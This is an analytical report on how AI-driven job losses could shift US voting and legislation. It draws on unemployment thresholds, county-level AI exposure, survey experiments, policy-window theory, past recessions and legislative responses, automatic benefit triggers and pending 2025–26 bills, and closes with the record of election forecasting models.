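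The rewritten version of Hall's forecast starts from 4.1 percent unemployment, or 41 people in every 1,000 in the labor force. If 20 more lose their jobs and all of them keep looking, the rate reaches the 6.1 percent cut-off. If 12 of the 20 stop looking, 49 people are unemployed in a labor force of 988, and the rate is 5.0 percent. If the same share stopped looking, about 46 people in every 1,000 would have to lose their jobs before the rate reached 6.1 percent, more than twice as many as when everyone keeps looking. A forecaster can guard against missing these losses by also tracking the share of people in their twenties who have a job.

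Slow hiring is probably also harder for the public to notice than a factory closure, because local news reports closures but not jobs that were never advertised.

### Who loses work, and where

Import competition and robots hit manufacturing areas, whereas AI does more of the work of programmers, marketers and analysts, who mostly live in and around big cities. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) measures exposure from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude model. It gives tasks that Claude completes with little human input twice the weight of tasks that people and Claude do together, then averages the scores over each county's mix of occupations.

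Of the 100 counties most exposed to AI, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and those 62 hold 75 percent of the group's population. A Brookings analysis of automation from before generative AI found the opposite pattern. Machines could do 47.5 percent of tasks in congressional districts that voted Republican in 2018 and 44.7 percent in Democratic ones.

Muro and colleagues warn that the correlation comes from where people with certain skills live and does not show that AI changes anyone's vote. Other Brookings researchers stress that exposure also differs from job loss, because AI may make an exposed worker more productive.

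Many of the counties most exposed to AI, such as Manhattan and San Francisco, are so Democratic that a swing there would change few results. Among the swing states, Arizona and Georgia are in the top 15 for exposure, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin are in the middle, and Nevada is last. Exposure also varies little between states, from about 10 percent to 17 percent, whereas Chinese imports hit Leicester more than twelve times as hard as Camden. If AI affects most places to a similar degree, more of its political effect will be a national response, which comparisons between counties can't measure.

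It is unclear whether well-paid office workers will lose the most. McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. More than 70 percent of the declining employment could be in the lowest-paid 40 percent of jobs, mainly in office support, sales and transport. If so, the workers affected would be more like those whom earlier shocks displaced. However, a Burning Glass analysis that Guastella (2026) discusses in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job "boom"?* finds that the gap in unemployment between workers without and with degrees has shrunk, which fits the view that well-paid office workers will lose the most.

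### Reweighting an estimate by hand

When groups respond differently to a shock, a forecaster can adjust an old estimate by weighting each group by its share of the people AI affects. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) provides numbers for an example. It uses millions of job postings to measure the share of labor demand in each American county that came from AI jobs. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.4 points between 2020 and 2024, when a Democrat held the White House.

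Antoniades and colleagues attribute the gain of about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas to moderates who rewarded the president for a better local economy, and the gain of about 2 points in Democratic strongholds mainly to educated workers who moved in for the jobs. The effects look large for an increase of about 0.1 percent in AI's share of vacancies. They may partly reflect educated places shifting toward the Democrats, although the study controls for broad local changes.

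If the overall figure is an average of the two, the share w of Republican-leaning areas in it follows from

5w + 2(1 − w) = 3.4,

which gives w = 0.47. In the 100 most exposed counties, only 25 percent of people live in counties that voted Republican. With that share, the average is 5 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75, or 2.75 points. The match is rough, because a county can vote Democratic by a narrow margin without being a stronghold.

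A forecast about job losses should perhaps leave out the 2 points, because newcomers who bring their party loyalty with them are not reacting to the economy. The last column of the table omits these points.

| Weights | Share in Republican-leaning areas | Average with effects of 5 and 2 | Average with effects of 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the study | 47% | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| The 100 most exposed counties | 25% | 2.8 | 1.3 |

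Reweighting lowers the effect by about a fifth in one case and by nearly half in the other. If voters react to lost jobs as they do to new ones, and the same reductions apply to Hall's one-for-one rate, a two-point rise in unemployment lowers the incumbent's vote share by 1.6 or 1.1 points instead of 2. With the same forecast error as before, an incumbent party that starts at 51 percent then has a 58 or 51 percent chance of losing instead of 63 percent.

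So a large change in who loses work moves this forecast by 5 to 12 percentage points. But reweighting corrects only for the mix of groups. If laid-off programmers react differently from everyone in the original data, reweighting can't account for it. The presidency also depends on the swing states, which would need different weights.

### Whom voters would blame

Voters often failed to connect lost jobs with earlier automation. Gallego and Kurer say this is because technological change is complicated and hard to see, people find it more natural to blame outsiders, and politicians prefer to talk about trade and immigration.

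The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three studies to test whether telling Americans about the threat automation poses to jobs would change their policy views. It changed their beliefs about the facts but not their views on policy. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants remained as opposed to immigration and trade as before, and the Berkman Klein Center (2019) at Harvard reports that they did not become more supportive of programs to prepare workers. Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign on the threat of automation, but it did not win broad support.

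The result might differ for people who have already lost work. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, a survey experiment with Americans, Ladreit (2022) found that displaced workers' nationalist preferences disappeared once they knew the cause of the shock. Unlike most of Zhang's respondents, these workers have a reason to care about the cause.

AI is more visible than industrial robots because hundreds of millions of people have used it and a few famous companies make it. But those companies are domestic, so they don't fit the habit of blaming outsiders, and voters can't punish them unless a candidate runs against them. Borwein and co-authors (cited by Battiston and colleagues in a study discussed below) found that candidates who promise to protect workers gain fewer votes when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring.

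Much therefore depends on the parties. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches about AI and work became more common but were still under 1 percent of the total in 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were to promote or invest in AI, 21.8 percent to regulate or restrict it, 20.6 percent to train workers and 2.3 percent to compensate those who lose out.

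The radical right, which gained votes because of robots and import competition, mostly sides with business on AI. The radical left pushes hardest for restrictions. Parties in government are more likely than parties in opposition to describe AI as an opportunity, so a party's position could change when it loses office. In the United States, Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects Democrats to find an anti-AI line more attractive than Republicans do, because one wing of the Democratic Party already campaigns against large corporations. If Leicht is right, AI job losses would help Democrats, as rising unemployment often does, rather than the nationalist right, which benefited from robots.

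### Fear before loss

In most studies of past shocks, people reacted to losses that had already begun. With AI, much of the public already expects losses. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

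Everyone else first read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation. The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Demand for policy rose after the gloomier messages, but mobilization did not. About 45 percent of the control group were willing to sign a Change.org petition, and the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered that by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, which would help explain why parties have said so little about it. Almost 43 percent of the sample said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did, or one signature for every fourteen people who said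 they would. A forecaster who sees a poll in which 40 percent of workers say they would protest against AI should expect a similar gap between what people say and what they do.

People also worry more about the country than about themselves. In surveys in the United States and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, but only a quarter were worried about their own prospects. Scientific information about the likely effects made people less worried.

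In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three work tasks and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). The encouraged group was no more afraid of losing their jobs than the other group. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see benefits in AI, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat or to want the government to limit it. Even so, they placed themselves further to the left and wanted the government to do more to provide training. The increase in support for training came entirely from men, whose support rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Haslberger and colleagues think people expected to gain from AI themselves but were concerned about others, which is a form of sociotropic thinking.

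The experiment took place before most workplaces had adopted AI. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, says that people may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely.

Studies disagree on whether workers who fear automation want compensation or redistribution, but more consistently find that they want limits on technology. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that Spaniards who worried about technology wanted to slow it down, but were hardly more likely to want compensation. In a later experiment cited by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The workers became more supportive of taxes on automation and of AI regulation, but not of ordinary redistribution. But Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation*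 (2023) summarizes an experiment in which fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and plan to join a union rather than retrain. Support for limits on technology is also unusually broad. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, finds no difference in support for AI regulation by occupation or ideology.

Money may also be a poor substitute for work. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with funding from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Only 26 percent valued their job mainly for the pay. One worker in five would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary. The income workers would accept to leave their job was lower by 2 to 4 percent of salary for each standard deviation increase in how likely they thought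 AI was to take it.

Jacobs also found that people who expected AI to damage their industry tended to be more pessimistic about politics and more likely to believe the system is rigged. The link was strongest among people who value work for its purpose, companionship or status. A single survey can't show which came first, and pessimists may expect the worst of both AI and politics. But if fear of AI does cause the political discontent, cash payments will calm fewer people than past experience with compensation suggests.

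People fear AI job losses before they happen, which changes what a threshold could look like. Because 64 percent of people already want politicians to intervene, rising unemployment can add at most 36 points to that figure, so a poll on that question is unlikely to show a large jump. Forecasters would do better to look for a jump in the number of people who act or who call AI their most important issue. Headlines exaggerate the second number. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI matters more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion, but AI was still far down the list of issues that the pollster, Blue Rose Research, ranked in January.

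### How far the old estimates carry over

The best argument for applying past estimates to AI is that robots had already violated several of the assumptions that AI violates. Gallego and Kurer describe research finding that Spanish firms that adopted robots grew and hired, while jobs disappeared at other firms. In Germany, existing workers kept their jobs when robots arrived, but factories stopped hiring young people. So the votes that Frey and colleagues and Anelli and colleagues linked to robots were also responses to a shock that raised output and reduced hiring. Many of the voters who reacted to earlier shocks had not lost work themselves, so it matters less exactly whose jobs AI takes. And moderates in 2024 seem to have rewarded the president for AI jobs, as the theory of economic voting predicts.

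However, nobody has yet measured how people vote after AI has taken jobs in large numbers. Antoniades and colleagues studied a period of AI hiring under one Democratic president, so a forecaster can't be sure how much of the effect arose because the party was in office and how much because it was Democratic. With a Republican in office in 2028, the two explanations give opposite predictions. Gallego and Kurer stress that technology has created more winners than losers, and that the winners tend to support the status quo. The balance of winners and losers could be different with AI, and it could change from year to year.

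The direction of the effect seems likely to be the same for AI job losses if pay falls along with jobs. Which party gains is much less certain. Any threshold based on the unemployment rate is also much less certain, because that rate may not capture AI job losses.

Uncertainty about the size of the effect can have little effect on the incumbent's overall chance of losing. Suppose the incumbent party loses 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points of the vote for each point that unemployment rises, and each rate is equally likely. If the party starts at 51 percent, a two-point rise in unemployment gives it a 50, 63 or 75 percent chance of losing. The average is 63 percent, the same as if the party were certain to lose one point of the vote for each point of unemployment.

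A mistake about what voters respond to would change the forecast much more than reweighting, which moved it by 12 points at most. In the example where unemployment rises two points during a boom, the same party has a 74 percent chance of losing if voters care only about jobs and a 28 percent chance if they care only about growth. The most useful number to watch besides unemployment is therefore the real pay of the typical worker, which would show whether voters were sharing in the boom.

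## From public anger to new law

Even if forecasters knew exactly how many votes AI job losses would shift, they would still have to predict how Congress and the president would respond. Political scientists have two main accounts of when governments change policy, and they imply different timing.

### Three conditions for a window

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon's 1984 study of American federal policymaking. Kingdon described three "streams" that develop separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem the government should solve. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups change what politicians are willing to do. A large policy change becomes possible when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and a favorable political moment come together.

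High unemployment is at first only what Kingdon called a condition. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) explains that it becomes a problem when enough people believe that somebody must change it. A crisis speeds this up but does not guarantee it. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, cites Thomas Birkland's finding that a crisis is more likely to create an opening for new policy when its causes are clear and organized groups are ready to act. Signé also describes a 2024 study of social media and Congress by Daniel Schiff, which found that public attention to AI influenced what members of Congress paid attention to when the topic was the economy, but not when it was ethics. AI job losses may therefore get Congress's attention more easily than other worries about AI.

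Developing a proposal is usually the slowest part of making new law. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), attention can switch quickly from one problem to another, while specialists need much more time to make an idea workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Advocates therefore prepare their solutions first and wait for a problem to attach them to. Many opportunities for policy change arise, but most pass before anyone can use them.

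Job losses by themselves can meet only one of the three conditions for a new law. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the public comes to see AI job losses as a problem for the government, a 60 percent chance that a workable bill is ready, and a 30 percent chance that Congress and the president are willing to pass it. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 5.4 percent. If unemployment passes a threshold that raises the first chance to 90 percent, the combined chance triples to 16.2 percent. It can't exceed 18 percent unless at least one of the other two chances also rises. Both probably would, because a slump changes who wins elections and prompts specialists to write bills.

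Signé describes a later version of the theory, by Nicole Herweg and co-authors, that divides the window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, which determines whether it passes. Vetoes and party numbers matter mostly in the decision window. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, Xinhua reported, and will take over in January 2027. That should help a bill on AI and jobs get a hearing, but until January 2029 it will need Donald Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. These dates are examples of what Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, calls predictable windows. Forecasters know them in advance, but they can't know the date of a wave of layoffs.

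### Long stillness and sudden bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed the other account, punctuated equilibrium, in 1993. Policy in most areas hardly changes for years because a small group of officials, companies and experts controls both how people understand the issue and which institution decides it. When outsiders break this monopoly, often by taking the issue to a different institution, policy can change a great deal in a short time.

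The best evidence comes from budgets. *Explaining Punctuations* plots changes in categories of American government spending from 1947 to 2009. There are more tiny changes, fewer middling ones and more huge ones than in the bell curve that gradual adjustment would produce. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern in many Western democracies (*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, 2009).

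The difference is large for the rare events that interest a forecaster. The Laplace distribution, a simple curve with a high peak and fat tails, puts 1.4 percent of changes more than three standard deviations from the average, while a bell curve puts 0.27 percent there. Beyond five standard deviations, the Laplace curve puts nearly 1,500 times as many changes as the bell curve. Someone who estimates the chance of a sweeping law from the size of ordinary yearly adjustments will put it far too low.

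Jones and Baumgartner (2005) trace bursts of policy change to limited attention. Governments ignore most of the information they receive and then overreact to some of it, and institutional obstacles make the bursts sharper. If the gap between what voters want and what the law provides grows by one unit a year, and Congress acts only when the gap reaches five units, the law stays the same for four years and then changes by five units in the fifth, even though public pressure grew steadily. So policy can jump without a kink or a jump in how people vote, and the evidence for such kinks and jumps in voting is weak.

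But nobody can observe the gap or the limit directly, so this theory mostly helps forecasters estimate how often sweeping change happens. If it has come at random about once every 20 years in some area, the chance of it in any two-year period is about 10 percent.

### Twelve rises in unemployment

Past rises in unemployment give a more specific rate. Measured from low point to peak instead of between elections, the American unemployment rate has risen by two percentage points or more 12 times since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly series began in 1948. In the table, a major law is one that cut taxes, paid for public jobs or extended unemployment benefits across the country. The lag runs from the month the rise reached two points to the month the president signed the law. A negative lag means the law came first.

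| Period | Rise (points) | Month the rise reached two points | Major law within 24 months | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–49 | 4.5 | May 1949 | None | – |
| 1953–54 | 3.6 | December 1953 | Cut in excise taxes, March 1954 | 3 |
| 1957–58 | 3.8 | January 1958 | Longer unemployment benefits, June 1958 | 5 |
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | February 1961 | Longer benefits, March 1961 | 1 |
| 1969–70 | 2.7 | September 1970 | Public jobs, July 1971 | 10 |
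| 1973–75 | 4.4 | November 1974 | Public jobs and longer benefits, December 1974 | 1 |
| 1979–80 | 2.2 | June 1980 | Ronald Reagan's tax cut, August 1981 | 14 |
| 1981–82 | 3.6 | April 1982 | Longer benefits, September 1982 | 5 |
| 1989–92 | 2.8 | October 1991 | Longer benefits, November 1991 | 1 |
| 2000–03 | 2.5 | April 2002 | Business tax cuts and longer benefits, March 2002 | −1 |
| 2007–09 | 5.6 | October 2008 | Recovery Act, February 2009 | 4 |
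| 2020 | 11.3 | April 2020 | CARES Act, March 2020 | −1 |

A major law followed or slightly preceded 11 of the 12 rises, with a median lag of three months. Where Congress passed several laws, choosing the main one takes judgment. For the 2007–09 slump, for example, someone else might choose the tax rebates that Congress approved in February 2008, eight months before the rise reached two points. Reagan's tax cut is a doubtful case because he had campaigned on it for other reasons.

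In 2020 Congress acted before the published unemployment rate rose. When Trump signed the CARES Act, a relief law of about $2 trillion, on March 27, the latest published rate was February's 3.5 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics didn't publish the April peak until May 8. But legislators had seen businesses close, and the day before the signing the Labor Department reported 3.3 million new claims for unemployment benefits in a single week. Any forecast that waited for the unemployment rate to pass a threshold would have come after the law was passed.

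The table doesn't prove that unemployment caused these laws. Congress also cuts taxes in good times, as it did in December 2017 with unemployment at 4.1 percent, so some of the 11 laws might have passed anyway. The laws also differ greatly in size. The minimum used earlier for a sharp policy shift, $50 billion in one year, is about 0.16 percent of today's GDP. The 1971 jobs law authorized $2.25 billion over two years, or roughly 0.1 percent of GDP a year at the time, so it would fall below that minimum.

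More importantly for Hall's forecast, none of the 11 laws punished whoever had caused the job losses. The clearest law of that kind is the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the regulation of banks in July 2010, 21 months after unemployment had risen by two points. That is one case in 12, or about 8 percent. The closest precedent for a law about AI is the Manpower Development and Training Act of March 1962, whose supporters wanted to retrain workers displaced by automation. It came 13 months after unemployment had risen by two points, whereas Congress had lengthened benefits after one month. Kingdon's theory explains the difference, since a new kind of program or regulation needs more preparation than adding weeks to an existing benefit.

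The Great Depression shows how long a political response to job losses can take. No monthly survey existed, but later estimates put average unemployment at 3.2 percent in 1929, 8.7 percent in 1930 and 24.9 percent in 1933, so it must have risen by two points during 1930 at the latest. Congress raised tariffs in 1930, with a bill it had begun before the crash, and lent money to the states for relief in 1932. A much larger response needed a new president and a new Congress. The New Deal began in March 1933, about three years after the two-point rise, and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in August 1935.

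In Free Systems, Hall attributes the New Deal to pressure from strikes and from rivals such as Huey Long, the Louisiana senator who wanted to redistribute wealth. He adds that the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had also hurt the financial elite. In an AI boom, the owners of the winning companies would be richer than ever and better able to fight laws they disliked.

### The slow case

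Congress responded to these slumps in months, but the response to the China shock took more than 16 years. China joined the WTO in December 2001, and the United States imposed broad tariffs in 2018, first on steel and aluminum and then, from July, on Chinese goods. The shock barely showed in the national unemployment rate. American factories lost more than 3 million jobs between 2000 and 2007, partly because of Chinese competition, but unemployment was 4.4 percent in early 2007.

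Legislators from the hardest-hit places did react much sooner. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, the same Hall whose forecast is discussed here, studied House votes from 1990 to 2010 in *How Legislators Respond to Localized Economic Shocks* (2015), using the same measure of local import shocks as Autor and colleagues. Representatives of districts hit harder by Chinese competition voted in a more protectionist direction on trade bills but no differently on other bills. The effect was strongest where the incumbent was most at risk of losing the seat.

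Feigenbaum and Hall found that Chinese import competition had no effect on whether incumbents won re-election or which party held the district. They think legislators protected themselves by changing their votes on trade bills. Autor and colleagues did find a shift toward Republicans in the House, though mostly in 2010, the last election Feigenbaum and Hall covered. If legislators can satisfy angry voters with roll-call votes, a forecaster may see no swing at the polls even while the coalition for a new law grows.

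Even that coalition can fail to change the law. In September 2010 the House voted 348 to 79 for a bill targeting countries, mainly China, that kept their currencies undervalued, but the Senate never passed it. In Herweg's terms, an agenda window opened but a decision window did not.

The president then imposed the tariffs of 2018 using powers that Congress had granted in 1962 and 1974, so no new law was necessary. The largest American response to the China shock would not have counted as a sharp policy shift under the earlier definition, which requires a federal law. A forecast about AI therefore needs a separate question about presidential action. Such action is a real possibility, since Garekar reported in June that Trump was preparing to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their leaders.

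*Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by David Autor, Anne Beck, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared places more and less exposed to the trade war of 2018 and 2019. American tariffs neither brought jobs back to the industries they protected nor reduced employment there. Other countries' retaliatory tariffs reduced employment, mainly in farming, and federal payments to farmers made up for only part of the job losses.

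Even so, the tariffs helped Republicans. People in places with more protected industries became less likely to call themselves Democrats and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and for Republicans in Congress. Retaliation weakened this support only a little. Politicians can evidently gain votes from a visible attempt to protect workers, whether or not it succeeds. A ban on some use of AI could appeal to politicians for the same reason.

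### Triggers written into law

Congress can also write a threshold into law so that a program starts automatically when unemployment reaches it. The policy response then jumps at that level by design, and forecasters can look up the threshold instead of estimating it.

The main American example is Extended Benefits, which Congress created in 1970. It gives unemployed people 13 more weeks of payments, or 20 in the worst-hit states, when their state meets certain conditions. Under one set of conditions, which states may choose to adopt, the state's unemployment rate must average at least 6.5 percent over three months, and that average must be at least 110 percent of the rate in the same months of either of the two previous years.

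Suppose a state's unemployment rate rises from 5.4 percent to 6.6 percent and stays there. The new rate is 122 percent of the old one, so the program starts. After one year, the rate is the same as the year before but still 122 percent of the rate two years earlier, so payments continue. After two years, the rate matches both earlier rates, and the program stops even though unemployment has not fallen. This rule is reasonable for a recession, but not for jobs that AI has eliminated permanently. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* makes the broader point that Congress did not design unemployment insurance for lasting changes in the economy.

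The program's other trigger, which applies in every state, counts only people receiving unemployment benefits, so it leaves out graduates who never found a first job. Anthropic (2026) observes that the triggers can act late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. Congress lengthened benefits after every slump in the table from 1973 onward except that of 1979–80.

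The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019, would act faster by having the government automatically send payments to households after a half-point rise in the unemployment rate. Congress has not adopted it. If it had, payments would have gone out in the summer of 2024, when the rate met the condition but no recession followed. A threshold low enough to provide early help will sometimes trigger unnecessary payments.

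Proposals for AI differ in what they measure and how bad things must get. Hall wants AI companies to make their commitments to compensate workers now, because a promise made in a calm period is easier to keep to in a crisis. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger and has three tiers:

- At about 5 percent, it proposes investment accounts for every American, training grants and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs.
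- At about 10 percent, it proposes longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have exhausted them or can't find a first job, and rules that slow the pace at which companies replace workers.
- Above historical peaks, it considers new taxes, including levies on AI use, and a universal basic income, though it does not yet recommend any of them.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of the company's April 2026 paper, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", but does not specify them. The company calls its ideas early and exploratory. The table compares the rules for a country that starts at 4.1 percent unemployment.

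| Rule | Unemployment rate that activates it | Does it depend on AI as the cause? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm's payments | 4.6% | No | Proposal |
| Extended Benefits, optional trigger | 6.5% in a state | No | Law |
| Anthropic, second tier | About 10% | No | Proposal |
| Anthropic, third tier | Above 10.8%, 14.8% or 25%, depending on which peak counts | No | Proposal |
| OpenAI | Not defined | Yes | Proposal |
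| Hall's company commitments | Not defined | Probably, since they cover AI job losses | Proposal |

At 6.1 percent unemployment, the cut-off in the rewritten version of Hall's forecast, a typical state would get nothing from the optional trigger. Workers would need a new law at the same level where Hall expects backlash to begin. Anthropic's second tier has a much higher threshold of 10 percent. American unemployment has been that high in only 15 months since 1948, and in past slumps Congress usually acted long before it reached that level. Anthropic also recommends watching wages and the share of people in work but sets no cut-offs for them, so its trigger could miss people who stop looking for jobs.

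Triggers that depend on the cause of job losses have a different weakness, because someone has to decide which jobs were lost to AI. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* argues that help should reach all unemployed workers, not only those who can prove they lost their jobs to AI. It warns that earlier federal programs failed because they were too narrow. A rule based on total unemployment avoids having to identify the cause, but it would also pay out in an ordinary recession.

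Hall writes that no major American economic policy of modern times came before the disruption it addressed. Extended Benefits is a partial exception, because it was already in place for every recession after 1970. But Congress passed that program after several earlier recessions, and has no such experience with AI. A trigger removes the need to wait for a political opening later, but Congress would need such an opening to pass the trigger in the first place.

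### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Congress has so far produced many proposals on AI and jobs but little law. Brookings described Washington in late June 2026 as mostly at an impasse, with an "ideas soup" instead of a plan. States have gone further, particularly in health care, education and the creative industries.

| Measure | Where | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state regulation of AI | Congress, 2025 | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
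| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make employers disclose layoffs caused by AI | Congress, 2025 | Bipartisan, still a bill in June 2026 |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, with a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock | Senate, 2026 | Bernie Sanders announced it in June 2026 |
| Limits on managers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers | California, 2025 | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
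| Bans on using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals | Illinois, 2025 | Law |
| Taxes on companies that replace workers, or loss of their subsidies | New York | Introduced |
| Right to retraining | New Jersey and Congress | Introduced in New Jersey, not advancing in Congress |

Any federal bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A forecaster who counts cosponsors will also have to restart the count from zero.

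The range of proposals can widen quickly. In May, Hall wrote that no state or federal bill responded to mass displacement with populist measures. Within a month, Senator Sanders had introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies. But introducing a bill doesn't make it likely to pass, and Garekar gives several reasons for Washington's caution. AI job losses are spread out instead of concentrated like factory closures, technology companies are major donors, and unions represent few of the office workers at risk.

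Unions sometimes get results without legislation, and these would not appear in a count of laws. Members of the NewsGuild won an arbitration case that forced Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools in May 2026.

Leicht argues that there is enough political support for new policy, but too few proposals that a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce as a bill tomorrow. Leicht finds that the leading options fail this test. A universal basic income loses support once opponents persuade voters that they would be paying for others. Few people would see a guaranteed share of computing power as a replacement for a salary. A policy of making AI assist workers would go against the direction of the technology, because companies are building AI systems to work independently. Barriers to adoption would slow AI for a while, but competitors elsewhere would not face them.

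If no better proposals appear, Leicht expects politicians to adapt existing measures, such as tariffs, antitrust cases or restrictions on automated ports. Hall expects the same in a populist wave and names data center moratoriums as the most readily available idea. Both arguments follow Kingdon's logic that proposals already prepared when a policy window opens have the best chance.

There are now many more proposals, which partly answers Leicht, but most still fail the same test. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), many of OpenAI's ideas would become viable only if AI disrupted the economy badly enough to scramble the country's political coalitions. Leicht's four options also leave out longer unemployment benefits, the measure Congress has used most. These benefits are familiar, need no agreement about AI and have passed under presidents of both parties. Leicht's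 argument is therefore stronger for new kinds of law than for relief.

Even a surge of concern about jobs might not produce agreement on regulating AI. In a second essay, Leicht points out that Republicans are in office while AI spreads and depend on the technology industry's support, so they would find it hard to campaign against AI. They could say that AI is creating construction and factory jobs, and that the losses fall on professionals in Democratic cities. That argument would be easier to maintain if the losses stayed in those cities. Until at least January 2029, a punitive federal law needs a Republican president to abandon that position or enough Republicans in Congress to override a veto, while a relief law requires neither.

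## How such forecasts have performed, up to the 2026 midterms

Economists and political scientists have published forecasts of American presidential elections for more than forty years. Their record shows how reliably forecasters can predict votes from job losses. There is far more data on this step than on the later steps from votes to policy.

### Elections the models had not seen

A model's fit to past elections is a poor guide to how well it forecasts, because the researcher chose the variables after seeing the results. Some models, like Hibbs's, seem to explain about 90 percent of past results. Nate Silver compared such claims with the models' forecasts over a 16-year period. In a passage that The American Prospect quotes, he reported no relationship between the vote forecast for the incumbent candidate and the vote the candidate received.

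Sixteen years contain at most five presidential elections, so a decent model could have looked useless by bad luck. But a model should at least beat guessing that the incumbent party will get 50 percent of the two-party vote every time. The party's actual share was between 46 and 55 percent in all nine elections from 1992 to 2024, and that guess would have missed by 2.2 points on average.

Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, explain that forecasters tend to be overconfident because most ignore the uncertainty in their estimated slopes, their choice of variables, and the step from the popular vote to the Electoral College. They built a model that allows for all three and applied it to state results from 1952 to 2012. With predictors of typical strength, the 95 percent interval for a forecast should be about ±7 points nationally and ±10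 points in a single state.

If errors follow a bell curve, ±7 points implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. A candidate with a forecast of 52 percent would then lose the popular vote 29 percent of the time. A modeler who claims a standard deviation of 1.5 points would put that risk at 9 percent. The earlier calculation for Hall's two-point rise in unemployment assumed a standard deviation of 3 points, and the chance of losing rose from 37 to 63 percent. With 3.6 points, it rises from 39 to 61 percent, so the conclusion hardly changes.

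In 2016, Ray Fair's equation predicted that Hillary Clinton would win 44 percent of the two-party vote, but she won 51.1 percent. A model by the political scientist Alan Abramowitz, which combined growth, presidential approval and the incumbent party's time in office, predicted 51.4 percent for Donald Trump, who won 48.9 percent and the presidency. In the second quarter of 2020, the economy shrank at an annual rate of about 31 percent, far outside anything in the data. Abramowitz dropped growth from the model that year and relied on approval.

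Grimmer, Knox and Westwood found that neither polls nor fundamentals such as the economy have clearly given better forecasts of recent presidential elections, though forecasters who use polls often say their method is better. They also warn that success in other kinds of elections doesn't settle the matter. Evidence accumulates slowly. If the incumbent party's true chance of losing is 63 percent in every election, a forecaster who says 63 percent will have a Brier score 0.017 lower (better) on average than one who says 50 percent, but luck moves the difference by about 0.13 in any one election. It would take about 210 presidential elections, or nearly 850 years, to have an even chance of a statistically significant gap.

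### A threshold against a straight line

Most of the evidence for thresholds in voting comes from how well models fit the data used to build them. Even on those data, adding a threshold hardly changed R-squared in Kappe's model or in Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck's, so these thresholds are unlikely to improve forecasts of new elections much.

The table uses public figures for a small test of three forecasts on the last three presidential elections. The straight line uses Hall's rate, so the incumbent party loses one point from its previous vote share for each point unemployment rises and gains one for each point it falls. The kink uses the same rate when unemployment rises, but the party gains nothing when it falls, which is the extreme form of grievance asymmetry. The last column assumes that the party repeats its previous share.

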